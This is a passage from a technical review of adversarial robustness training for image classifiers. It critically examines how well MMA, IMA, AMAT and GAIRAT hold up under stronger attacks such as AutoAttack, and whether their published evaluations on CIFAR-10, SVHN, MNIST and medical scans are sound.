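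The FAB results suggest that the curvature of the network's scores matters too. At each step, untargeted FAB approximates every class boundary as flat and moves towards the nearest one. It would choose correctly in the three-class example, where the boundaries are flat. On MMA-32, robust accuracy was 4.71 points lower under targeted FAB than under untargeted FAB, the largest drop among the 32 CIFAR-10 networks on which Croce and Hein ran both versions. Apparently, the class that looks nearest in the flat approximation is often not the easiest to reach. This could also help explain why the logit margin was a poor guide to the margin for the MMA model that Ngnawé and colleagues studied.

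MMA's training may have left these weaknesses in place. AN-PGD, its search for the boundary point, is also untargeted. If it keeps finding the boundary with B, training keeps pushing that boundary away and may leave the boundary with C close to the image. But this can't be the whole explanation, because standard adversarial training also uses untargeted PGD, and making the attack targeted lowered the robust accuracy of the network Mądry and colleagues trained that way by only 1.75 points.

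### Transfer attacks in the original tests

The results of Ding and colleagues already contained a sign of this problem. Their direct PGD attacks missed perturbations that transfer attacks then found. Transfer attacks are normally weaker because they are computed on other networks and don't use the gradients of the network under test.

The table shows how many percentage points of robust accuracy each network lost when Ding and colleagues added transfer attacks. OMMA-32 is MMA-32 trained without the additional clean loss.

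| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-8 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| TRADES | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| PGDLS-32 | 0.38 | 3.25 | 5.21 | 5.78 |
| MMA-12 | 0.20 | 1.29 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| MMA-20 | 1.85 | 5.42 | 4.31 | 1.68 |
| MMA-32 | 3.02 | 11.10 | 11.89 | 8.26 |
| OMMA-32 | 7.39 | 16.90 | 15.63 | 9.31 |

At 8/255, transfer attacks lowered MMA-32's robust accuracy from 50.20% to 47.18%. Croce and Hein measured almost the same direct result, 50.12%, using APGD with cross-entropy, so Ding and colleagues had run their untargeted attacks competently. Transfer attacks revealed about a third of the total overestimate, and targeted attacks revealed the rest.

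Adding transfer attacks lowered MMA-32's robust accuracy much more at larger radii. At 16/255, it fell from 30.01% under direct attacks to 18.91%. Such a large drop makes the 18.91% figure doubtful too, and Croce and Hein tested MMA-32 only at 8/255. The original case for MMA-32 over PGD-8 rests largely on its 6.6-point lead at 16/255. If PGD-8 kept its accuracy, a further drop only slightly larger than the one AutoAttack caused at 8/255 would remove that lead.

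Stronger attacks also reduce accuracy more when the hinge threshold is larger, which weakens the earlier conclusion that any sufficiently large threshold works. MMA-32's accuracy under AutoAttack is 41.44%, lower than the 43.42% that MMA-12 reached in the original test. AutoAttack would probably lower MMA-12's accuracy too, but perhaps by less, because transfer attacks lowered it by only 0.20 points. Some or all of the apparent benefit of a large threshold may therefore come from the original attacks being less effective against MMA-32.

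Ding and colleagues pointed out that the gap doesn't come from the MMA algorithm alone. They describe the gap as almost zero for MMA on MNIST, although their figures for the l-infinity norm are 0.98 points at a radius of 0.3 and 2.92 at 0.4. PGDLS-32 also has a gap on CIFAR-10, even though it uses standard adversarial training with a gradually increasing radius. Training with large perturbations may be part of the cause, but the gap for MMA-32 at 8/255 is eight times as large as that for PGDLS-32.

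### The SPSA check

To check whether misleading gradients had inflated their results, Ding and colleagues tested their l-infinity MMA networks with SPSA, an attack that needs only the network's outputs. SPSA makes small random changes to an image and estimates a gradient from how the outputs respond. They used 2,048 samples for each estimate and ran the attack for 100 iterations. SPSA never succeeded on an image where PGD had failed, so they concluded that such gradient masking was probably not the reason for MMA's robustness or for the transfer gaps.

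The check covered only the first 100 test images, and an attack that fails on all 100 could still have a true success rate as high as about 3%. But the sample was large enough to reveal an error as large as the one AutoAttack found. If the original test had wrongly counted 5.74% of all images as robust, a sample of 100 should contain about six of them, and the probability that it contains none is only about 0.3%. SPSA was therefore probably too weak to break these images.

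An attack that estimates gradients would have this weakness if the exact gradient points towards the wrong class, because an accurate estimate points the same way. Square Attack doesn't estimate gradients, but it was also much weaker than PGD on MMA-32, leaving robust accuracy at 55.53%. A gradient-free attack's failure to find new adversarial examples is evidence against broken gradients only if the attack is strong enough to find those the other attacks missed.

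### How far this is gradient masking

MMA-32 shows gradient masking in the broad sense, because its gradients mislead untargeted attacks and make it look more robust than it is. But the effect is mild compared with defences that hide or destroy gradients. Targeted APGD, which also relies on gradients, came within 0.30 points of the AutoAttack result. By contrast, Square Attack beat every gradient-based attack on the defence with abruptly jumping scores.

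The cross-entropy and untargeted DLR attacks gave almost the same result on MMA-32. Only the DLR loss is unaffected by the scale of the scores, so vanishing gradients are not the problem either.

The results for different step sizes also point to a mild effect. Croce and Hein found that PGD steps of twice the radius usually work worse than shorter ones. Where the long steps work best, Croce and Hein suspect that the defence has made the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient attacks, so something closer to random search does better. With cross-entropy and no momentum, switching from steps of a quarter of the radius to steps of twice the radius lowered the robust accuracy of MMA-32 by 0.2 points. The same switch lowered the robust accuracy of a network trained with feature scattering, one of the defences with strongly imbalanced gradients, by 9.5 points.

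MMA-32's loss also falls between those of the sound and the broken defences in the overall results. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, 15 lost less than MMA-32 relative to their reported figures, at most 5 points each, and the other nine lost between 11.5 and 40 points. MMA-32 kept most of its robustness but lost enough to reverse a comparison between networks that had been only a few points apart.

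Ma and colleagues classify imbalanced gradients as a subtle form of gradient masking that the usual checks don't detect. If MMA-32 has them, that would explain why it passed the SPSA check but did much worse under targeted attacks.

### Later attacks

AutoAttack's 41.44% is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Ma and colleagues built a set of attacks that first optimise one part of the loss and then the whole loss. They report that the set beat AutoAttack on most of the 17 defences they tested. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

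RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test, also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, and publishes the lowest known robust accuracy for each network. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 table with entries up to 2024. MMA-32 was 80th of 95 networks, and its best known robust accuracy was still 41.44%. The network of Mądry and colleagues was 75th, with 44.04%. Stronger attacks had lowered the figures for some other networks, such as the defence with jumping scores, which fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The absence of a lower figure for MMA-32 is only weak evidence that 41.44% is accurate, because researchers have less reason to design special attacks against a network so far down the list.

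### The l2 norm and MNIST

MMA's reported results held up much better in the other two tests. The table compares them with AutoAttack's results, using an l2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and an l-infinity radius of 0.3 on MNIST. Engstrom and colleagues' network comes from a public software library for robust training.

| Test | Network | Clean | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 | MMA-1.0 | 88.02% | 66.18% | 66.09% |
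| CIFAR-10, l2 | DDN training | 89.05% | 67.6% | 66.44% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | Engstrom and colleagues | 90.83% | 70.11% | 69.24% |
| MNIST, l-infinity | MMA-0.45 | 98.95% | 92.59% | 91.40% |
| MNIST, l-infinity | Mądry and colleagues | 98.53% | 89.62% | 88.50% |
| MNIST, l-infinity | TRADES | 99.48% | 95.60% | 92.81% |

In the l2 norm, AutoAttack lowered the MMA result by only 0.09 points, and using the targeted version of the DLR attack made a difference of 0.44 points. The reported figure was therefore accurate, but MMA-1.0 had the lowest clean and robust accuracy of the five CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested in this norm. It was also the smallest of the three CIFAR-10 networks in the table.

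This result is little evidence of how robust MMA is with larger thresholds. The tested network's clean accuracy identifies it as MMA-1.0, which has the lowest l2 threshold that Ding and colleagues used. Transfer attacks had lowered its robust accuracy at a radius of 0.5 by only 0.01 points, so there was little reason to expect a large drop. MMA-3.0, which had the best average of the l2 MMA networks, lost 1.20 points to transfer attacks at a radius of 1.0 and 4.22 points at 2.0. Its robust accuracy at those radii may fall further under targeted attacks, as MMA-32's did.

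On MNIST, MMA and the network of Mądry and colleagues each lost just over a point, and MMA kept its lead of 2.9 points. TRADES lost more but was still 1.4 points ahead of MMA. MMA's largest reported advantage on MNIST was at a radius of 0.4, where Ding and colleagues measured 85.24% for MMA-0.45 and close to zero for the other two networks. Croce and Hein did not test that radius, but AutoAttack would have to find very many new perturbations to close such a large gap.

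Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on MNIST. It lowered MMA-0.45's accuracy to 91.42%, compared with 94.58% for the best gradient-based attack in AutoAttack. Gradient masking would produce such a gap, but the network of Mądry and colleagues has one too (88.56% compared with 90.57%). Gradient attacks seem to be less effective on robust MNIST networks in general.

### Limits of the comparison

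The CIFAR-10 comparison at 8/255 is between networks of different sizes: MMA-32 is a WideResNet-28-4, while the network of Mądry and colleagues is a much larger WideResNet-34-10. PGD-8 would be a fairer comparison because it has the same architecture as MMA-32, but Croce and Hein did not include it. Its robust accuracy was 46.47% in the tests of Ding and colleagues. If AutoAttack lowered this by 0.64 points, as it did for the network of Mądry and colleagues, PGD-8 would have a robust accuracy of about 45.8%, more than four points above MMA-32. This is only an estimate, but it is supported by the fact that PGD-8 had almost no transfer gap. Network size is therefore unlikely to explain why MMA-32 was less robust than the network trained with standard adversarial training.

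Croce and Hein also tested only one checkpoint of MMA-32. A second MMA-32 network, trained with a different seed, was 1.2 points less robust at 8/255 than the first in the original tests. Random variation of that size could account for part of the 2.6-point deficit. Transfer attacks also lowered the second network's robust accuracy by less, 2.28 points instead of 3.02, so AutoAttack might have lowered it by a different amount too.

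Ding and colleagues chose checkpoints by the average margin that AN-PGD measured on validation images, which could have contributed to the overestimate. If untargeted search overestimates margins more at some checkpoints than at others, this rule favours those with the largest errors.

Radii larger than 8/255 would also be fair tests of a network whose training rewards margins of up to 32/255. The network of Mądry and colleagues was trained at 8/255, the radius of the test, whereas MMA-32 uses some of its capacity for larger margins. Testing MMA-32 and PGD-8 with AutoAttack at 16/255 would show whether MMA-32 is more robust at that radius.

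## Increasing-margin adversarial (IMA) training and its evidence

Like MMA, increasing-margin adversarial (IMA) training trains on points near the decision boundary and uses a separate perturbation length for each image. But IMA starts with a small length for every image and lets it grow by at most a fixed step per epoch (one pass through the training data). Linhai Ma and Liang Liang of the University of Miami developed IMA with medical images in mind, where a large loss of accuracy on unperturbed images may be unacceptable.

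*Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* exists in several versions with different experiments. An early version covers four datasets in the l-infinity norm and two of those also in the l2 norm. A later version uses only the l2 norm and adds CIFAR-10, two more comparison methods and medical image segmentation. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are accuracies under a 100-step PGD attack.

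### How the radius grows and shrinks

IMA stores a radius for every training image and sets it to a small value Δ at the start. In each epoch, it processes an image as follows:

1. Classify the clean image. If the prediction is wrong, train on the clean image only.
2. If the prediction is right, run BPGD, which looks for a point where PGD's path crosses the boundary within the stored radius.
3. Compute the loss on the clean image and on the point that BPGD returns, and update the weights.
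4. If BPGD found no boundary point, add Δ to the radius. If it found one at distance d, replace the radius r with the mean of the two, (r + d)/2.
5. Reduce any radius above a fixed maximum, ε_max, to that maximum.

The table follows one image through five epochs with Δ = 0.5. The distance to the boundary changes because training keeps moving the boundary.

| Epoch | Stored radius | Distance to the boundary | Boundary point found | New radius |
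|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.20 | No | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.30 | No | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.40 | Yes | 1.45 |
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.60 | No | 1.95 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 1.65 | Yes | 1.80 |

If the boundary then stayed at 1.65, the radius would shrink to 1.73, then 1.69, and continue towards 1.65. Taking the mean also limits the effect of a single poor search, since the distance BPGD finds depends on the direction PGD took.

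When the search fails, one version of the algorithm trains only on the clean image, while another also trains on the last point of PGD's path, which the classifier still gets right.

One version's pseudocode also departs slightly from the rule in step 4. Its search returns the midpoint of the last interval, which can lie on either side of the boundary. The radius shrinks only if the classifier misclassifies that midpoint. Otherwise it grows, even though BPGD found the boundary. If each side were equally likely, the radius would settle about 2Δ above the true distance on average. In the experiments, Δ was small enough for this to matter little.

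The loss for one image is

L = (1 − β) · L_clean + β · L_boundary

where β is a weight between 0 and 1, normally 0.5. For a misclassified image, IMA uses the clean loss for both terms, so the image still counts in full.

### Differences from MMA

| | MMA | IMA |
|---|---|---|
| Search range | Up to 1.05 times the hinge threshold | Up to the stored radius |
| Search line | From the image through PGD's last point | Between two successive points on PGD's path |
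| Boundary | The true class has a probability of one half | The predicted class changes |
| New stored radius | The distance found | One step larger, or halfway to the distance found |
| Weight on the clean image | 1/3 | 1 − β, normally 1/2 |
| Justification | A formula for the gradient of the margin | An argument about balance between classes |

The change in the stored radius affects training most. An MMA radius can jump from almost zero to the hinge threshold in one epoch if the search finds nothing closer. An IMA radius can't exceed MΔ in epoch M, however far the boundary seems. IMA's schedule resembles that of PGDLS, which gradually raises one radius for all images, except that each IMA radius stops growing when BPGD finds the boundary.

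The theory behind MMA also gives IMA some support, because it doesn't depend on which algorithm found the boundary point. Ma and Liang instead argue that IMA reaches an equilibrium.

### The equilibrium argument

Consider the boundary between two classes, i and j, to which the network gives probabilities p_i and p_j. An image of class i contributes a loss of −log p_i at its boundary point, and an image of class j contributes −log p_j. Suppose the boundary points of the two classes have the same distribution along the boundary. Each location then contributes both losses equally, and their sum satisfies

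−log p_i − log p_j ≥ −2 log((p_i + p_j)/2)

The two sides are equal only when p_i = p_j. With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of the two losses is lowest when both probabilities are one half, where it is 2 log 2, or about 1.39. At 0.6 and 0.4 it is 1.43. The probabilities are already equal on the boundary, so moving the boundary would only raise the loss.

If the distributions differ, the boundary moves. Suppose three boundary points of class i and one of class j lie at almost the same location. The loss there is lowest when p_i is 0.75, so training makes the network assign the location to class i. This moves the boundary towards the images of class j and shrinks their margins. Ma and Liang describe the two losses as forces pushing against each other, and they expect the boundary to stop moving when the local densities of boundary points are equal.

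Satisfying the equilibrium condition doesn't mean that the margins are as large as possible. Suppose each image is a single number, with one image of class A at 0 and one of class B at 10. Wherever the boundary lies between them, both images have the same boundary point, so the two classes' distributions of boundary points match and the condition holds. But a boundary at 5 gives both images a margin of 5, while a boundary at 2 gives them margins of 2 and 8.

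The condition is stricter in two dimensions. If the boundary between two images is a straight line, their nearest boundary points coincide only when the boundary is perpendicular to the line joining the images. Requiring the points to coincide therefore determines the boundary's angle but not its position. Ma and Liang acknowledge that an equilibrium may not leave the two classes' images equally far from the boundary, and they call IMA a heuristic method "not derived from any theory".

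The gradual growth of the radii is a better reason to expect a boundary near the middle. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the boundary starts at 2 and both radii grow from 1 in steps of 1. A's radius reaches the boundary first, while B's is still far from it. A's boundary point then pushes the boundary towards B until B's radius reaches it too, near 5. Ma and Liang picture this process as balls that expand around the images until they collide.

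The picture assumes that the boundary moves as fast as the radii grow and that both classes have similar numbers of images near it. If three images of class A were at 0 and one of class B at 10, class A would have three points at the boundary and class B would have one, wherever the boundary lay. The boundary would therefore keep moving towards B until the loss on the clean images stopped it. The equilibrium analysis leaves out this clean loss, on the grounds that it converges quickly in experiments.

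In images with thousands of pixels, boundary points from different classes may rarely lie close together. A flexible network can then bend the boundary away from each point separately. Ma and Liang accept that IMA overestimates the margins of some images because they have no counterpart in another class to stop their radius from growing. Here they use "margin" to mean an image's distance to the boundary of an ideal classifier, beyond which the original label is wrong.

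As evidence, they cite validation accuracy on clean images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, which fell from 93.05% after 10 epochs to 90.17% after 60. They consider overestimated margins the only explanation, because ordinary training showed no such decline. But nobody knows the ideal boundary for photographs, and accuracy could also have fallen because the network was too small to fit both the clean images and the growing perturbations.

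### Results on Moons

Moons is an artificial dataset of points in the plane whose two classes form interleaved crescents. Because the data has only two dimensions, the training points can cover the space well, so the conditions for an equilibrium are much easier to meet. The table shows results from the early version, in the l-infinity norm.

| Training | Clean | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
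| Ordinary | 100% | 99.75% | 93.50% | 60.60% |
| Standard adversarial | 99.75% | 95.70% | 90.95% | 82.20% |
| TRADES | 99.60% | 95.75% | 90.60% | 82.55% |
| MMA | 100% | 99.30% | 88.20% | 59.70% |
| IMA | 100% | 99.75% | 97.55% | 82.30% |

IMA clearly leads at 0.2 and matches the best methods everywhere else. Ma and Liang also plotted the boundary and found it close to the middle between the crescents, which supports the picture of colliding balls in a case where it should work.

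The comparison with MMA is less convincing because MMA did slightly worse than ordinary training at every radius above zero. This suggests that something went wrong with its settings or training in this experiment.

### Results on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN

The next table also comes from the early version but uses the l2 norm. Fashion-MNIST consists of small grayscale images of clothing in ten classes. DDN is Rony and colleagues' training method. The larger radius for standard training is 3.0 on Fashion-MNIST and 2.0 on SVHN.

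| Training | Fashion clean | Fashion 1.0 | Fashion 3.0 | SVHN clean | SVHN 0.25 | SVHN 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, radius 1.0 | 90.86% | 65.49% | 5.13% | 87.30% | 75.04% | 26.54% |
| Standard, larger radius | 91.72% | 58.59% | 33.25% | 86.63% | 71.95% | 28.83% |
| TRADES | 91.76% | 49.77% | 18.57% | 86.52% | 69.03% | 12.38% |
| DDN | 86.66% | 69.89% | 34.09% | 86.49% | 73.96% | 31.83% |
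| MMA | 89.26% | 69.27% | 26.51% | 87.65% | 75.18% | 32.15% |
| IMA | 88.81% | 69.14% | 30.46% | 89.95% | 77.31% | 29.82% |

IMA, MMA and DDN training perform similarly, and none is best on every test. On SVHN, IMA has the highest clean accuracy of the three and does best against small perturbations, while MMA and DDN training do better against large ones. On Fashion-MNIST, DDN training is more robust than IMA at perturbation radii of 1.0 and above, but its clean accuracy is two percentage points lower. Ma and Liang describe IMA as slightly better than MMA on Fashion-MNIST and on par with it on SVHN. IMA's lead was larger on Moons, and they attribute the difference to a lack of training data in high-dimensional space.

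In the l-infinity norm, IMA led MMA on Fashion-MNIST by 5.2 points at a radius of 0.1 and by about 1 point at 0.3. On SVHN, the two were within a point of each other up to a radius of 0.02, and MMA was ahead at larger radii.

IMA's much larger leads over standard adversarial training and TRADES are hard to interpret because some of those networks had clearly failed to train. On SVHN in the l-infinity norm, the TRADES network classified 92.43% of clean images correctly but only 9.95% at a radius of 0.005. Its measured accuracy then rose from 3.71% at 0.04 to 18.85% at 0.1. True robust accuracy can't rise with the radius, since a larger radius includes every perturbation that a smaller one does. PGD must therefore have missed many perturbations that cause misclassification at the larger radii.

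Standard adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST with an l-infinity radius of 0.3 failed in a similar way, with 91.32% accuracy on clean images but only 36.37% at a perturbation size of 0.05. Ma and Liang's version of standard adversarial training gives equal weight to clean and perturbed images, whereas Mądry and colleagues train only on perturbed ones. The networks may have learned to recognise clean images and strongly perturbed ones separately, without becoming robust to smaller perturbations.

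### The effects of β and ε_max

Ma and Liang later varied β on Fashion-MNIST in the l2 norm.

| β | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.46% | 79.95% | 67.59% | 43.29% | 28.27% |
| 0.5 | 88.98% | 80.73% | 69.64% | 47.62% | 32.42% |
| 0.9 | 86.82% | 80.74% | 72.16% | 50.96% | 33.51% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by half a point but raises robust accuracy at a radius of 2.0 by more than four points. Raising β to 0.9 lowers clean accuracy by another two points, for a smaller gain in robust accuracy. With β at 0.9, IMA has about the same clean accuracy as the DDN network in the earlier table. It is 2.3 points more robust than that network at a radius of 1.0 but 0.6 points less robust at 3.0. DDN training's apparent advantage on Fashion-MNIST therefore largely reflects a different balance between clean and robust accuracy.

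The maximum radius also affects this balance, and users can adjust it without retraining. Because the radii grow during training, a network saved after 10 epochs has trained only on small perturbations. Ma and Liang tested the same SVHN run at several stages.

| Epochs | Largest possible radius | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 93.45% | 74.67% | 45.33% | 10.84% |
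| 20 | 0.67 | 92.70% | 78.80% | 56.86% | 20.59% |
| 30 | 1.00 | 92.34% | 79.51% | 59.92% | 25.57% |
| 60 | 2.00 | 89.69% | 76.82% | 60.50% | 31.90% |

A user who needs a certain clean accuracy can watch the validation accuracy and keep the last network that meets the target. This is an advantage over standard adversarial training, which fixes the radius and so needs a separate run for each one. PGDLS should offer the same choice, since it also raises its radius during training.

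For the same reason, the results give only limited support to Ma and Liang's claim that IMA doesn't suffer from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls as training continues. They base this claim on the last checkpoint always being the best, which they measured at large radii, such as 1.0 on SVHN. At a radius of 0.25, test accuracy peaked after 30 epochs and then fell by 2.7 points. The growing training radius could explain both trends without any overfitting.

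The IMA paper also concludes that a very large ε_max is harmless. On SVHN, raising it from 2.0 to 4.5 changed accuracy by less than a point at every radius. But with 60 epochs and a growth step of 2/60, no sample's training radius can exceed 2.0, so raising ε_max above that has no effect. Unless these runs lasted longer than the 60 epochs used elsewhere on SVHN, they repeated the same experiment.

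The same problem affects the runs on Fashion-MNIST with maximum radii of 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0. Their accuracy at a radius of 1.0 ranged from 67.74% to 69.64%. If these runs are repetitions too, that range indicates how much results vary by chance, and a lead of a point or two on Fashion-MNIST is weak evidence that one method is better.

### CIFAR-10

The early version left out CIFAR-10 because of data augmentation. Training on CIFAR-10 normally uses randomly shifted and flipped copies of each image, and each copy has its own margin. MMA stores one radius for all copies of an image, which Ma and Liang considered unsatisfactory. They lacked the storage and computing power to generate a fixed set of copies with separate radii.

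The later version does include CIFAR-10, using the same WideResNet-28-4 design as Ding and colleagues. IMA training ran for 100 epochs, starting from an ordinarily trained network. The table shows results in the l2 norm.

| Training | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMA, ε_max = 1.0 | 89.35% | 65.30% | 37.08% | 17.73% |
| IMA, ε_max = 3.0 | 88.07% | 66.13% | 41.07% | 23.09% |
| MMA-1.0 | 88.02% | 66.19% | 37.80% | 15.61% |
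| MMA-3.0 | 82.11% | 64.25% | 47.61% | 33.48% |
| PGD-1.0 | 83.25% | 66.69% | 46.11% | 26.16% |
| PGD-2.0 | 71.05% | 59.80% | 47.92% | 35.39% |

Ma and Liang took the MMA results from Ding and colleagues, and the PGD results match theirs. These figures leave out transfer attacks, so MMA-3.0 scores 47.61% at a radius of 1.0 instead of the 46.41% it scores with them included. IMA wasn't tested against transfer attacks either, so the comparison is fair in this respect.

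Increasing ε_max from 1.0 to 3.0 lowers IMA's clean accuracy by 1.3 points, while the same change in MMA's hinge threshold lowers MMA's by 5.9 points. Ma and Liang attribute the smaller drop to IMA's training points, which they say are less likely to cross the ideal boundary. But MMA also gains far more robustness from the change. At a radius of 1.5, MMA-3.0 is 10 points more robust than IMA with an ε_max of 3.0.

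IMA does best when models are compared at equal clean accuracy. With ε_max = 3.0, it matches MMA-1.0 in clean accuracy and in robustness at 0.5, but it is 3.3 points more robust at 1.0 and 7.5 points more robust at 1.5. Some of this advantage could come from starting with a trained network or from other differences in the training recipe. The main comparison in the later version is also of this kind. It compares IMA with a maximum of 1.5 to other methods with a maximum of 1.0, because 1.5 lowered the other methods' clean accuracy too much.

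IMA with ε_max = 3.0 has a slightly smaller mean margin (about 0.81) than PGD-1.0 (0.84) or MMA-3.0 (0.85), estimated by joining the points in the table with straight lines and counting margins only up to 1.5. IMA keeps more clean images on the correct side of the boundary but leaves them closer to it. A higher β might increase its margins but lower its clean accuracy, as it did on Fashion-MNIST.

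### COVID-19 scans

IMA's main medical test used 2,482 lung scans from hospitals in São Paulo, about half of them from patients with COVID-19. Ma and Liang trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish infected from uninfected patients and tested it on 400 scans. The later version also compares IMA with friendly adversarial training (FAT), which stops PGD soon after the classifier gets an image wrong, and GAIRAT, which gives more weight to images that seem close to the boundary. The table shows accuracy in the l2 norm.

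| Training | Clean | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.75% | 9.98% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard, radius 10 | 93.50% | 92.25% | 89.50% | 83.50% | 53.50% |
| Standard, radius 20 | 95.25% | 25.50% | 20.00% | 21.50% | 22.50% |
| TRADES | 97.25% | 12.75% | 10.25% | 11.00% | 19.75% |
| FAT | 90.00% | 88.00% | 81.50% | 64.25% | 16.00% |
| GAIRAT | 92.50% | 88.25% | 72.50% | 50.25% | 12.50% |
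| DDN | 90.25% | 88.50% | 84.75% | 78.75% | 59.75% |
| MMA | 89.00% | 88.50% | 84.25% | 80.00% | 57.50% |
| IMA | 91.25% | 90.25% | 87.75% | 83.25% | 57.00% |

Standard adversarial training at a radius of 10 does better than IMA on clean scans and at every radius up to 5. IMA does better only at a radius of 10, by 3.5 points, or 14 scans. Ma and Liang acknowledge that standard adversarial training should be good enough for this application, since noise much larger than 5 would come only from a malfunctioning scanner.

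The paper also proposes using IMA to find a suitable radius for standard adversarial training. Based on the margins that IMA estimated on the training scans, a suitable radius was about 10, and standard adversarial training failed at a radius of 20. One IMA run could therefore replace a search over many radii. This would save computing time, but IMA would then be only a tool for tuning another method. The early version of the paper reached the same conclusion for the l-infinity norm, with a radius of 0.1 based on IMA's margins.

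IMA's lead over the other adaptive methods is small for a test set of this size. At a radius of 5, it classifies 13 more scans correctly than MMA. Its larger leads over TRADES, FAT and GAIRAT are weak evidence about those methods, because all three used a maximum radius of 30, three times the best radius for standard training. The accuracy of TRADES also rises from 10.25% at a radius of 3 to 48.75% at 30, the same warning sign as on SVHN.

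### Segmentation and detection

The later version of *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* extends IMA to segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image, for example as heart or background. The network is nnU-Net, which configures itself for each dataset, and the tests used magnetic resonance images (MRI) of the heart, hippocampus and prostate. Segmentation is usually scored with the Dice index, which is 1 when the predicted and true regions coincide and 0 when they don't overlap.

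Segmentation has no single decision boundary, because an attack can change some pixel labels and leave others correct. In *Adaptive Adversarial Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of DNNs*, Ma and Liang (2022) therefore replaced the misclassification test with a limit on the loss and called the method adaptive-margin adversarial training (AMAT). An image's "margin" in AMAT is the largest perturbation that training can use without harming performance on clean images, rather than the distance to a boundary.

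AMAT first needs a network with ordinary training. It sets a loss limit, ξ, to the mean of that network's losses on the clean training images, or to the mean plus two standard deviations. AMAT then runs PGD within each image's stored radius and trains equally on the clean and perturbed images. If the loss on the perturbed image is below ξ, the radius grows by a fixed step. Otherwise, AMAT replaces the radius with the average of the current radius and the perturbation's length. If the loss is a sum of several terms, each term has its own limit, and the radius grows only if every term is below its limit.

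The shrinking rule comes from IMA but probably has much less effect in AMAT. IMA's search returns a boundary point that may lie well inside the stored radius. AMAT has no such search, and PGD usually ends at or near the full radius. The perturbation's length is then almost equal to the radius, so their mean is too. A radius that has grown too large will therefore mostly stop growing rather than shrink.

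Ma and Liang tested AMAT on the three MRI datasets, on finding 19 anatomical landmarks in skull X-rays, and on detecting blood cells. They used l2 attacks with 100 steps of PGD or 10 steps of a simpler gradient method. They report that AMAT produced more robust models than standard adversarial training, with little loss of accuracy on clean images and almost the same training time.

The only method compared with IMA was standard adversarial training, at three or four radii per dataset. Ma and Liang explain that other well-known methods apply only to the classification of whole images. Some test sets were very small, with three heart scans, five prostate scans and 37 blood images, although each MRI scan contains many slices.

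AMAT also needs tuning. Ma and Liang chose its growth step for each dataset by training with several values and comparing the results on validation images. The best steps ranged from 0.5 for the hippocampus to 5 for the heart. They found performance wasn't very sensitive to the step unless it was too small for the radii to grow enough in the available epochs.

### Stronger attacks and independent tests

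The tests above used untargeted PGD, and IMA's search during training is also untargeted. MMA was likewise trained and tested with untargeted attacks, and its CIFAR-10 network in the l-infinity norm was much less robust against targeted ones. IMA could have the same weakness on datasets with many classes. This is less of a concern for the COVID-19 results, because with two classes an attack has only one wrong class to target.

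To check for misleading gradients, Ma and Liang attacked 100 test images per dataset with SPSA. On CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 1.0, IMA classified 41% of them correctly, compared with 40% for MMA. Ma and Liang concluded that IMA doesn't produce misleading gradients. This result is weak evidence, because MMA-32 had also passed an SPSA check before AutoAttack exposed its weakness.

The abstract of the paper's seventh version reports AutoAttack tests comparing IMA with eight other methods on six datasets. AutoAttack includes targeted attacks, so these tests address the main weakness of the earlier ones. The PGD results above don't show how well IMA performs against AutoAttack.

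All the published evidence for IMA and AMAT appears to come from Ma and Liang. Independent tests matter because several of the rival networks in their experiments failed to train properly. On CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 0.5, MMA-1.0 scores 66.09% under AutoAttack and DDN training scores 66.44%. IMA's scores at that radius are about the same, 65.30% to 66.28% depending on ε_max, but they come only from PGD, which is usually a weaker attack.

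## Methods that concentrate on the smallest margins

MMA and IMA adapt the perturbation length to each image. The methods in this section try to focus training more on images close to the decision boundary. GAIRAT and MAIL use the same perturbation radius for all images but give vulnerable images more weight in the loss. DyART estimates the margins themselves and uses a loss that rewards growth in small margins more than growth in large ones.

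### The case for weighting images

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), which introduced GAIRAT, bases the idea on networks' limited capacity. A ResNet-18 can fit the clean CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, but neither it nor larger networks came close to zero error on adversarially perturbed ones within 100 epochs. If a network can't fit everything, it should fit the images that most affect the boundary's position. Late in standard adversarial training, most training images already withstand PGD, and the paper argues that they outweigh the few vulnerable ones by their number and cause robust overfitting.

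The argument is weaker for robust accuracy at a single radius. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rises only when an image's margin grows past 8/255, so raising a margin from 1/255 to 3/255, or from 20/255 to 22/255, doesn't change it. Concentrating on the smallest margins should therefore help most on clean images and at small radii. It could lower robust accuracy at 8/255 if margins just above 8/255 shrink below it as a result.

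### GAIRAT

GAIRAT runs PGD with the usual fixed radius and uses the number of steps it takes to fool the classifier as a rough measure of distance. For each image, it counts how many of the K steps start from a point that the classifier still gets right. This count, κ, is 0 for a misclassified image and K for one that the attack never fools before the last step. The weight is

w = (1 + tanh(s + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

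where s shifts the curve. GAIRAT then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 in each batch. A very large s gives every image the same weight, which is standard adversarial training.

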